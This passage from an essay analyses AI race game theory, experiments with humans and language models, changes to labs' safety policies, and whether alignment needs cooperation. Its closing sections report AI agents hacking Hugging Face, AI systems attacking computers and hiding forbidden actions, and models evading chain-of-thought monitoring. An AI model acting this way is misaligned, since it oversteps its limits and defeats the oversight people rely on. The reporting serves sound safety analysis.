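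The cutoffs come from the cost of slowing down. A firm that paces instead of racing gives up half a unit of capability a year. If its rival also paces, the firm loses 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1 in profit growth. If its rival keeps racing, the firm loses 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Slowing down together is therefore worthwhile when it removes a hazard of more than 0.1, but slowing down alone is worthwhile for a leader only when the hazard is more than 0.25.

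Below the lower cutoff, no promise to pace is believable. A firm that races from a tie can't fall behind, because its rival has the same top speed. It faces the same danger as it would if both firms raced, and it earns at least as much. With a hazard of 0.05, it can therefore guarantee itself a payoff of at least 6.7 whatever its rival does. Above the upper cutoff, a firm prefers to pace when its rival is pacing, even if the rival would never react to being overtaken.

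Fudenberg and Koh's labels for the two outer cases, "racing only" and "pacing only", are a little too strong. Below the lower cutoff, their proof that racing is the only possible outcome from a tie on the threshold also requires the firms to be sufficiently impatient, and the firms in this example are not. Above the upper cutoff, they rule out only the strategy of always racing, because a firm with a small lead would gain by slowing down for a while.

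This kind of pacing is still cooperation, even without a signed agreement. The model therefore doesn't refute the strong claim that control will fail without cooperation, but it gives reason to doubt that rivals will cooperate only if forced.

### Why wanting to pace is not enough

In the middle case, both firms prefer joint pacing but may still race. Suppose the hazard is 0.15 and A expects B to race regardless. If A slows down from a tie, B takes the lead and creates the danger anyway, so A gets 2 instead of the 4 it would get by racing. A therefore races, and B does too if it expects the same of A.

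Even a leader may be unable to end the race. It can slow to the threshold and remove the danger for a time, but a rival that never stops racing will catch up and pass it. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, slowing until the rival catches up is worth about 1.5% less to the leader than racing on. If the rival would join it in pacing after catching up, the same slowdown would be worth more to the leader than racing on. As in the stag hunt, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

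Whether firms slow down also depends on where they start. If they are already above the threshold, they have to pause until safety catches up, and the danger continues while they wait. With a hazard of 0.15, level firms in the example will wait only if safety needs less than about a year to catch up, and otherwise they keep racing. Firms that would have paced from the beginning may therefore refuse to stop later, even though the danger is greater by then.

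Faster safety progress makes pacing easier because the firms give up less by keeping to the threshold. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower cutoff falls from 0.1 to 0.04 and the upper one from 0.25 to 0.1. A hazard of 0.15 is then above both cutoffs, so a firm would keep pacing if its rival does, even without the threat of a race. But a firm that is level with its rival and expects it to race regardless still does better by racing too.

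Firms that cooperate for profit will not necessarily choose the safest way to do it. Fudenberg and Koh show that in part of the middle case, where r plus the hazard is less than α, both firms can earn more by taking turns to develop beyond the threshold than by pacing, although taking turns exposes both to disaster. The example with a hazard of 0.15 meets this condition.

### What if progress is hidden?

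AI companies use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also consider firms that see a rival's progress only after a fixed lag, when the rival deploys its new model. A firm that cheats can use the lag to build a lead that its rival can never close.

In the example, with a hazard of 0.15 and a lag of L years, cheating is worth 10 − 6e^(−0.1L), which is 4 with no lag and approaches 10 as the lag grows. It reaches 5, the value of pacing, at a lag of about 1.8 years, so pacing can survive any shorter lag. If the hazard is only 0.11, the longest lag pacing can survive is about four months. Secrecy threatens pacing most when the firms only slightly prefer it to racing.

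Firms cannot sustain pacing if the hazard is below 0.1, even with complete openness, but they can sustain it at any lag if the hazard is above 0.25. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators track their internal research. Their model probably understates the danger of secrecy because it assumes that a hidden system creates no risk until its owner deploys it, whereas a superintelligence might escape from the laboratory before then.

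*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same two economists, examines a harder choice, in which a firm that stops can never restart. The danger comes only from developing new capabilities, so it ends when both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race always ends at or before a predictable level of capability. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and will then want to stop too. If the firms take too long to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes.

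When firms distrust each other, a modest improvement in monitoring could also make matters worse. In one example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and expects an irrational rival never to stop. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, rational firms can still in effect agree to stop together. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, they never stop, because each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped first. Below about 0.6 units, a rational rival would respond so quickly that it is worth stopping first. However, the example also assumes an extremely high risk of disaster.

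### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a much bleaker conclusion about a race that is already under way. Each of two players must decide whether to deploy AGI before the other does. Suppose the AGI has an 80% chance of working, costs 10 to deploy and is worth V to the winner. The loser gets nothing, and a disaster would cost each player 100.

The player that deploys first expects 0.8V − 20 − 10, where the 20 is its expected loss from a disaster. The other player expects −20, because it suffers the same disaster if the AGI fails. Since both expect to lose that 20, going first is better than letting the other player go first whenever V is above 12.5. But the expected payoff from going first is positive only if V is above 37.5.

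The "suicide region" lies between these two values. In it, players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. If V is 25, going first is worth −10 and going second is worth −20, so a rational player goes first if it is sure its rival will otherwise deploy. If the loss from a disaster doubles to 200, the top of the region rises from 37.5 to 62.5 but the bottom stays at 12.5, so the region grows without players becoming more cautious.

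Both players would be better off if neither deployed, because each would get 0 instead of a loss. The paper excludes this outcome by treating the rival's acceleration as given. In the middle case, Fudenberg and Koh's firms fall into a similar trap if each is convinced the other will race, but they can avoid it if each expects the other to respond to restraint. The suicide region therefore describes well what happens after trust is gone, but it is weaker evidence that trust could never have existed.

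The two models also differ on the effect of a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident. According to *Strategic Preemption*, an accident that merely convinces people that a disaster would be worse than they thought will not slow the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an accident could make pacing possible by convincing both firms that the hazard is 0.15 instead of 0.05. Pacing might still fail if neither firm believed that the other had reached the same conclusion.

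A warning shot could even speed up the race if each player thinks itself the more careful one. Suppose a player believes that its own AGI has an 80% chance of working and its rival's has 75%. It expects that going first would reduce the risk of disaster by five percentage points, which is worth 5 if a disaster counts as a loss of 100. It will now deploy if V is above 6.25 rather than 12.5. If a disaster counts as a loss of 200, it will deploy even if AGI is worth nothing to it. The paper calls this extra motive the "saviour premium" and attributes such reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

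Sharing the prize would remove the suicide region. In the original example, the loser would have to receive 40% of the value of a working AGI. A regulator could instead make anyone who deploys an uncertified system forfeit a deposit, but the deposit would have to be twice each player's loss from a disaster. According to the paper, nobody could afford this if the disaster were global ruin, though a smaller deposit would still discourage some deployments.

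### How much of the race is about the prize?

Sharing the prize should help a great deal if developers race mainly to win, but liability may matter more if they race mainly because they ignore the harm to others. Gan's model of three competing labs, introduced in the previous section, is an attempt to measure both.

The prize's share of the extra risk depends on which cause Gan removes first, as the previous section explained, and also on how dangerous a full-speed race would be:

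| Prize's share of the extra risk from racing | 75% chance of catastrophe | 25% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Prize removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Prize removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

If the chance of catastrophe is 25%, disregard for others matters slightly more, on average, than the prize. Since nobody knows the true chance, the model can't show which remedy deserves priority. It gives a better reason to use both, because the two causes make each other worse.

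Gan also asks what one lab could achieve alone. If it cut its capability research almost to nothing, its two rivals would reduce theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. That is a large drop for one lab to cause, but a common rule would bring the chance down to 6%.

This common rule would nearly halt capability research, limiting it to 0.06% of each lab's computing power for almost six years. If the labs would accept no more than an extra year, the best common rule would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe. Most of the benefit in Gan's model comes from a delay much longer than a brief pause.

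Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, a voluntary commitment by six AI and chip companies to safety controls and audits. The accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race. Audits might still lead the labs to do more safety work. If every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The labs would use some of the added safety to go faster, raising capability research to 75% of their computing power and leaving none for customers. If they used 25% for safety and also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%.

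Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold either, because each lab would gain by breaking it. But the labs in this model choose a fixed level of research and cannot punish a rival that speeds up. Reactions of that kind sustain pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Audits could therefore help in a way that Gan's model cannot show, by letting each lab see what the others are doing. The accord does not require companies to publish the results, which limits how much it can help labs monitor each other.

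### What the models leave out

All three models assume that time makes AI safer. Fudenberg and Koh's threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, and in *Strategic Preemption* a longer wait always improves the odds of success. Gan lets safety research continue during a pause, and finds that without this research even labs acting together would not slow down, because doing so would only prolong their exposure to dangerous systems.

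In practice, safety progress depends partly on how much developers spend on it. More spending could raise g and make pacing easier, but each firm would be tempted to leave the expense to its rival, since both benefit from a higher threshold. Safety progress could also slow during a pause if researchers need more capable models to study. Self-interest might therefore lead firms to wait without leading them to do enough safety work in the meantime.

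The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also agree on the hazard and know exactly where the threshold is. If they disagree about the hazard, one optimistic firm is enough to bring back the race, as in the simpler games. A firm that puts the hazard at 0.05 will race, so a rival that puts it at 0.15 will race too. Specialists who disagree about how hard alignment is are unlikely to agree on a safe speed.

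The more firms there are, the more likely it is that one of them will be an optimist. *Racing to Ruin* argues that its main result extends to any number of firms, because each firm that stops knows the others will see it and follow. This requires every firm to see each stop immediately and to trust the others' judgement, which may be easier for two leading companies than for five.

The players may also be states, and a state that is behind can learn from the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and gets about 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader pauses alone, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. A leading state could therefore pause briefly without any agreement and stay ahead, but it would lose its lead if it paused indefinitely.

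A joint pause between states becomes harder to sustain the longer it lasts. Computing power keeps growing, so a state that secretly resumes development can advance faster than it could have at the start. After two years, the follower would need less than six months to catch up, down from 12 months, and the leader would have less time to notice and respond. In Gan's main example, voluntary cooperation stops being sustainable after about 19 months. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no such deadline because a firm's top speed never changes.

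Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose once between pausing and racing, where a race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states are equally capable, the formulas give the same three cases as Fudenberg and Koh's model. If the winner takes everything and luck plays only a small part, the states race when a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. They pause when it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, and in between the outcome depends on trust.

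Unequal states can end up in a fourth situation, in which the stronger state pauses and the weaker one races. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". Suppose the stronger state would win 95% of the time if both made the same choice. It can pause and still expect to win, so it has little reason to take risks. The weaker state has almost no chance unless it races, so it will race unless a catastrophe is at least about 3.9 times as bad as winning is good.

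These calculations also treat each state as a single player with fixed goals. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American administration faces an election every four years and may prefer a quick success to a policy that would serve the country better in the long run.

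## Do people and companies behave as these models predict?

Players in most race models calculate risks and rewards correctly, but real people may not. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested this by having people play an AI race game online, and published the results in July 2026 as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 finished. Participants were about 28 years old on average, and 44% were South African. Each received £2 plus a bonus of up to £5.

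The participants played in pairs, each running a company. In every round both chose at the same time between a safe move, which took them forward 1 step, and an unsafe move, which took them forward 1.5 steps. They also earned points:

| | B plays safe | B plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A plays safe | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| A plays unsafe | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

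At the end of the race, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe. If the maximum was 60%, a winner who had played unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. The loser faced no such risk. Fernández Domingos and Han set the maximum at 10% for some pairs, 60% for others and 90% for the rest.

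### What the theory predicts

Suppose that each player either always plays safe or always plays unsafe. In a race of average length, two safe players tie and get 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 points each. Two unsafe players also tie and get 50 + 9 × 2 = 68, but only if they avoid a setback. An unsafe player beats a safe one and gets 100 + 9 × 2.4 = 121.6, again only without a setback, while the safe player gets 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. With a maximum risk of 60%, the expected payoffs are:

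| | B always safe | B always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A always safe | 59, 59 | 5.4, 48.6 |
| A always unsafe | 48.6, 5.4 | 27.2, 27.2 |

This is a stag hunt. If the maximum risk is below about 52%, a player gains by playing unsafe against a safe rival, so only mutual unsafe play is stable. If it is above about 92%, safe play is better even against an unsafe rival, so only mutual safe play is stable. Between those values, both outcomes are stable.

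Real players can also change their behaviour during the race. Someone who makes one unsafe move and then copies the rival's last move will beat an always-safe player by half a step, at little risk. Always playing safe is therefore never an equilibrium once Fernández Domingos and Han add copying strategies to the game. With a maximum risk of 10% or 60%, every equilibrium consists of unsafe play. At 90%, the only equilibrium is for both players to start safe and then copy each other, so they play safe throughout.

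### What the participants did

Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model, in which strategies that earn more become more common. Its predictions, as a later paper by Han and others reconstructed them, differ greatly from what people did:

| Maximum risk | Unsafe moves predicted | Unsafe moves observed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 2% | 56% |

People were more careful than the model predicted at low risk and far less careful at high risk. The model fits better if it assumes that strategies respond only weakly to payoffs and that players often experiment.

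Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90% risk than at 60%. The difference was about 3% of a standard deviation, which is practically nothing. They also expected a person's willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, to predict unsafe moves, but it did not. People played unsafe more often at 10% than at the higher risks, by about a third of a standard deviation, but the researchers added the 10% group only after seeing how the others had behaved. At that risk, two unsafe players also score slightly higher than two safe ones, with 61.2 points each against 59, so unsafe play there was hardly a failure to cooperate.

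After their predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people responded to their rivals' moves. For someone who had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. In the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others from the start, the ratio falls to about 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance.

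The experiment gives better evidence that people match a rival's recklessness than that falling behind makes them reckless, which is the finding in the paper's title. When both players had just played safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. This result is barely statistically significant, and is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first move. After a player had made an unsafe move, being ahead seems to have made another slightly more likely.

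Matching can also help cooperation, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But 56% of moves were unsafe even at the higher risks, so being able to react was not enough to keep most of these pairs safe.

The experiment had no comparison group of participants without a rival, so it cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. The danger also differed from the one in the cooperation argument. A setback hurt only the winner who had taken the risk, so a participant who let a reckless rival win was safe, whereas the loser of a race to superintelligence might die along with the winner. People may also take risks with £2 that they would not take with a company or a country.

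### Language models as players

Leaders may come to rely on AI systems for advice about such decisions. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reported how seven language models played the same game. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano played unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, and 73% to 83% for three Google Gemini models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, came close to the human average.

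Each AI model usually played much more uniformly than the human participants did. Pham and colleagues used a computer program to sort the games into eleven common patterns of play. The human games covered all eleven, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fit one of two. It almost always played unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, so it matched the theory more closely than people did.

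The models were also very sensitive to instructions. When the researchers changed their description of the executive of a model's company from the most cautious to the most willing to take risks, the share of unsafe moves rose by between 51 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among humans, measured attitude to risk made almost no difference.

If leaders took advice from such models, the advice could depend more on which model they used and how they worded the question than on the danger. An executive who described the company as bold might get bold advice. If many leaders relied on the same few popular models, their judgements could also become more alike. This would help if the models recommended restraint, but if the models shared a flaw, many leaders could make the same mistake at once.

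These are possibilities, since the models were playing a game and not advising anyone. Five of the seven were small, fast versions of their makers' systems. It is also unclear whether they understood the game. The researchers tested the comprehension of a different small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. When a model like that makes an unsafe move, the cause may be a calculation error.

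Models also differ widely in other games. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes dilemmas, and the models failed to choose the best action for the group 39% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus chose that action 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast chose it 2% of the time.

### When companies change their safety rules

Some AI companies have written their response to rivals into their safety policies. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, has allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. The clause is evidence that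 OpenAI expected competitive pressure, but it doesn't show that the company has adjusted its requirements in response.

The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of new models from months to days. Its sources were people familiar with the testing, and some of them blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both accounts could be true, and the length of a test is a poor measure of its quality.

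Anthropic has published a more detailed record. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, ties safeguards to the capabilities of its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy included a commitment to pause.

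In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment. It now lists what it will do regardless of its rivals separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations if its rivals don't. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. The company also told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

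This is the clearest first-hand evidence that competition has weakened a safety commitment. But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it changed the policy in anticipation. Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons too. It said that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act, and that one company might be unable to implement some of the strictest safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Even a company without rivals might therefore have had to change a commitment it could not meet.

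Other revisions had little to do with rivals, at least according to the policy's own record of changes:

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full assessments due after six months of improvements to a model, not three | Frequent tests left too little time for thorough ones |
| May 2025 | A security standard no longer has to cover sophisticated insiders | The main dangers it addresses do not depend on employees stealing a model |
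| February 2026 | No promise to follow the strictest safeguards alone | Overall risk depends on several developers |
| July 2026 | Complete risk reports go to at least 200 employees, not to all staff with regular clearance | Some information is too sensitive to share so widely |

A company that wanted to move faster could give technical reasons for relaxing its rules, so competition may have played a part in the other changes in the table too. A company could also blame competition to avoid admitting a commercial motive. A better test would compare how long the same company tests similar models when a rival is about to release one and when no rival is close to a release.

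### Promises that depend on rivals

The new policy contains three promises about competitors. Two of them apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
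- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic will be at least as careful as they are, and will delay if necessary.
- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

These promises resemble the strategies in the models. Anthropic promises to slow down if it has a large lead or if its rivals are careful too. None of the promises covers a close race against a careless rival, where the models predict the least caution. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not commit to doing so.

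The second promise is also hard to trigger, because one secretive competitor could prevent Anthropic from getting strong evidence about every competitor. As in a stag hunt, rivals might each be willing to slow down if the others did, but not do so because they don't trust each other enough.

### The race to the top

Competition could also improve safety. Anthropic hoped that publishing its policy would encourage other companies to adopt similar ones, which might then become industry standards or laws. It calls this a "race to the top". Companies might follow because having weaker safeguards than their rivals may make them look irresponsible to customers, employees and governments.

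Anthropic's verdict in 2026 was mixed. It counted as a success that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Some companies also began using classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests or answers, to keep people from getting help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish safety frameworks.

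The order of events does not prove that the others copied Anthropic. *Two Anthropics*, a 2026 essay written partly for investors, suggests that large laboratories facing similar pressure from regulators may have developed similar policies independently. It adds that this makes the race to the top hard to disprove. With only a few leading companies, all watching one another, there is no comparison group of developers that never saw Anthropic's policy.

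The influence on law is just as hard to judge. Anthropic says that the principles behind voluntary policies like its own helped inform the new rules. But it has also proposed legislation that would override state laws. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*) judged a leaked draft of its bill not clearly better than no bill, because it would have displaced so much state law.

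The practices that spread seem to have been fairly cheap. Anthropic said that it could introduce its safeguards against biological weapons on its own and at reasonable cost, but that this might not be true of stricter ones. Its promise to match a rival's better safeguard likewise applies only if the cost is comparable. A race to the top and a race to the bottom can therefore happen at the same time, because companies can copy cheap precautions while avoiding those that would weaken their competitive position. If controlling a superintelligence is expensive, the record so far gives little reason to expect companies to do it for the sake of reputation alone.

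Voluntary goals can still produce useful work. After giving up its firm commitment, Anthropic published a list of non-binding targets. One was to build an internal system at least as good at finding ways around its safeguards as all the outsiders it rewards for doing so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met this target in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic both set the target and judged whether it had met it.

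Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a greater sacrifice on 30 November: Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the danger of losing control depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

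A company that believed it had to race no matter what would not have paused general release. But a company can keep training new models and using them internally during such a pause. Rivals would then see less of its progress, which in Fudenberg and Koh's model makes it harder for firms to trust one another enough to slow down.

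## Can the technical problem be solved without cooperation?

The main objection to the claim that aligning a superintelligence requires cooperation is that developers need knowledge to make it safe, and one good laboratory might find that knowledge for everybody. In the race models, by contrast, developers gain safety by taking more time.

Whether a training method produces a controllable system depends on the method and the system, so a treaty between developers can't make a failing method work. If two laboratories used the same method to train the same system, one in a world where the leading developers had signed a treaty and the other in a world where they hadn't, the two systems would be equally easy or hard to control. A laboratory can therefore use a method that works even if its rivals are reckless.

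The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, is working on a plan of this purely technical kind. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes four steps:

1. Watch a model during training and detect new structure as the model acquires it.
2. Use that structure to improve an estimator, a program that predicts the model's behaviour from its internal workings.
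3. Give the estimator a description of the inputs the model will meet, and have it estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure.
4. Train the model further to bring that estimate down.

Ordinary testing can miss rare failures. If a model fails catastrophically once in a billion uses, a test of a million uses has about a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, yet the model would fail about a thousand times in a trillion uses. ARC's estimator would predict the failure rate without needing any observed failures. No step in the plan depends on what rivals do, but ARC still lacks some of what it needs, including estimators that work on a wide range of computations.

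The objection is right about how training works, but that is compatible with the cooperation argument. According to that argument, someone has to find a safe method, and every developer able to build a superintelligence has to use it, before anyone builds one by an unsafe method. Similarly, the laws of physics determine whether a bridge will stand, but its builder can still fail to take the time to do the calculations.

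### What counts as the technical problem?

Paul Christiano, who runs ARC, gave a well-known definition of the technical problem. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he called an AI "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what its operator wants, a definition that goes back to his essay *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018). Under this definition, an assistant that buys apples because it thinks its employer wants them is aligned, even if the employer would have preferred something else.

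Christiano wanted a name that would separate this problem from others, such as understanding what humans want or "solving philosophy". Many of those seemed much less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques.

The definition suggests that one laboratory could solve alignment alone, because it concerns only a system and its operator, not rival developers. It also narrows the goal to letting a developer build a system that tries to do what its operator wants. Achieving that would not make other developers use the same method, or stop people from using obedient systems against one another.

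Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, objected that using the narrow definition meant accepting Christiano's view of which problems matter most. Dai worried that an AI sincerely trying to help could still do great harm. It might give people powers they can't handle, or persuade them with moral arguments that are convincing but wrong.

Another researcher in the discussion was weakly optimistic that people would coordinate to deal with such problems. Dai asked why the same optimism didn't apply to intent alignment, since people could also coordinate to delay powerful AI until they had solved it. The other researcher answered that it is easier to agree on rules for technologies that don't exist yet than to interfere with a process already under way.

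Dai thought that coordination would most likely fail, so more people should look for technical solutions. Dai also saw the search as a way to win support for cooperation, because governments are unlikely to accept a slowdown that requires large sacrifices unless someone can show that the technical problem is too hard, and the people who have tried to solve it are best placed to show this.

*Why "Solving Alignment" Is Likely a Category Mistake* questions whether alignment is the kind of problem that has a solution. It compares alignment to parenting and diplomacy, which people have to keep working at because everyone involved keeps changing. A commenter replied that a system able to keep up such work indefinitely would itself be the solution. Until such a system exists, developers may have to repeat safety work for each new model. If this work delays a careful leader by a month per generation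 and its rival skips it, a three-month lead is gone after three generations.

### How many developers have to agree?

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) sorts strategies by how many people must cooperate. Some strategies need everybody, so a single defector can ruin them. Some need a majority, of voters or countries for instance. Others are local, so one group with enough talent and money can carry them out alone. Yudkowsky thought local strategies were ordinarily the most plausible. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but still easier than changing world politics, and winning over a majority takes years of work and a good deal of luck.

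People who expect a laboratory to solve alignment are hoping that it is a local task. Whether it is depends on the state of the race:

| Situation | Who has to hold back |
|---|---|
| A safe method costs almost nothing | Nobody, since every developer will want to use it |
| One developer's lead is longer than the safety work takes | Only the leader |
| Early aligned systems can contain later unaligned ones | The leader, or the few developers near the front |
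| None of these | Every developer that could build a superintelligence |

The strong claim, that control will fail without cooperation, is false if making AI safe takes almost no extra time or resources, or if one developer has a long enough lead. Containment could also make the claim false if someone can build the first aligned system without help.

### When can one developer pay alone?

The alignment tax is easiest to compare with a developer's lead if both are measured in months. Suppose the leader could finish an unsafe superintelligence today and its closest rival could finish one in three months. If making the system safe takes one extra month, the leader will have a safe system two months before its rival has any superintelligence, without needing anyone's help.

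If the leader is three months ahead and the safety work takes six months, the rival can finish an unsafe system three months before the leader's safe one is ready. For the safe system to come first, the rival has to wait at least three months. Unless the leader shares its method, the rival will need still more time to make its own system safe.

In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) would prefer a worldwide pause lasting decades, but wants a fallback in case nobody can arrange one. Safety-minded companies at the front would "burn" their joint lead, as Alexander puts it, by pausing for as long as it allowed and using their most advanced systems to study alignment. They would release a superintelligence they hoped was aligned just before a less careful company could overtake them.

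The fallback avoids the need for cooperation only if a single company is ahead. If two careful companies are tied and a careless one is two months behind, the careful companies can use those two months only if they agree to, because neither has a lead over the other.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that the fallback is effectively the same as an openly nationalistic plan to win the race. In both, people who believe they are the good side hurry to build powerful AI before the bad side can. This is a fair criticism of a company that speeds up to gain a lead, because it leaves everyone less time to study safety. It is a weaker criticism of a company that is already ahead and only has to decide how to use its lead.

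Nobody knows how much extra time aligning a superintelligence would take. Suppose, for illustration, that it is equally likely to take a month, six months, three years or thirty years. A developer with a three-month lead would then have a 25% chance of finishing in time without cooperation. If all the developers agreed to wait a year, the chance would rise to 50%, and if they waited five years, to 75%. With these numbers, the strong claim that cooperation is necessary is false, because a lone developer could finish in time, but cooperation could still triple the chance of doing so.

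### Is the tax close to zero?

Some alignment work is commercially useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, was key to making early AI assistants. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) judges most current language models to be pretty well aligned, but remains very worried about future ones. evhub would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after long reflection over what an average person would want.

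OpenAI's chief scientist takes a similar view. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". This is strong testimony because OpenAI profits from scaling, though the company may also want rules that would slow its rivals.

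Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, where a system tries to accomplish its task, from value alignment, where it acts on good principles even in unfamiliar situations or when its instructions conflict. Value alignment matters more in the long run because more capable systems will face situations increasingly unlike their training. Developers have two main ways to teach it, and both have known weaknesses.

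One way to align a model is to reward behaviour that fits a written set of principles. This works well on average, but it depends on what the training covers. For example, in 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They respected a boundary against manipulating people, but took other actions that went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them. The other way is to build on good patterns in the text a model first learns from. But a model trained heavily to achieve very hard objectives can learn to twist its well-meaning thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal.

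Since neither method is reliable, developers need to monitor their models. OpenAI has mainly relied on reading the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki says that OpenAI can rely on this less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI does have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it out.

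Anthropic has the same problem. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. That makes it more important to look inside the model, which is the aim of interpretability research. But Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted most of its effort from fully understanding how models work to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting bad intentions that a model doesn't put into words.

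Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A complete account of a model's workings would have been the most convincing check on a superintelligence, and two of the leading teams no longer make it their main goal. Their decisions don't prove that such an account is impossible, since Anthropic's team also had urgent work to do: AI systems had attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. But Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team doesn't think any current line of research will provide highly reliable safeguards against a superintelligence (cited in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*).

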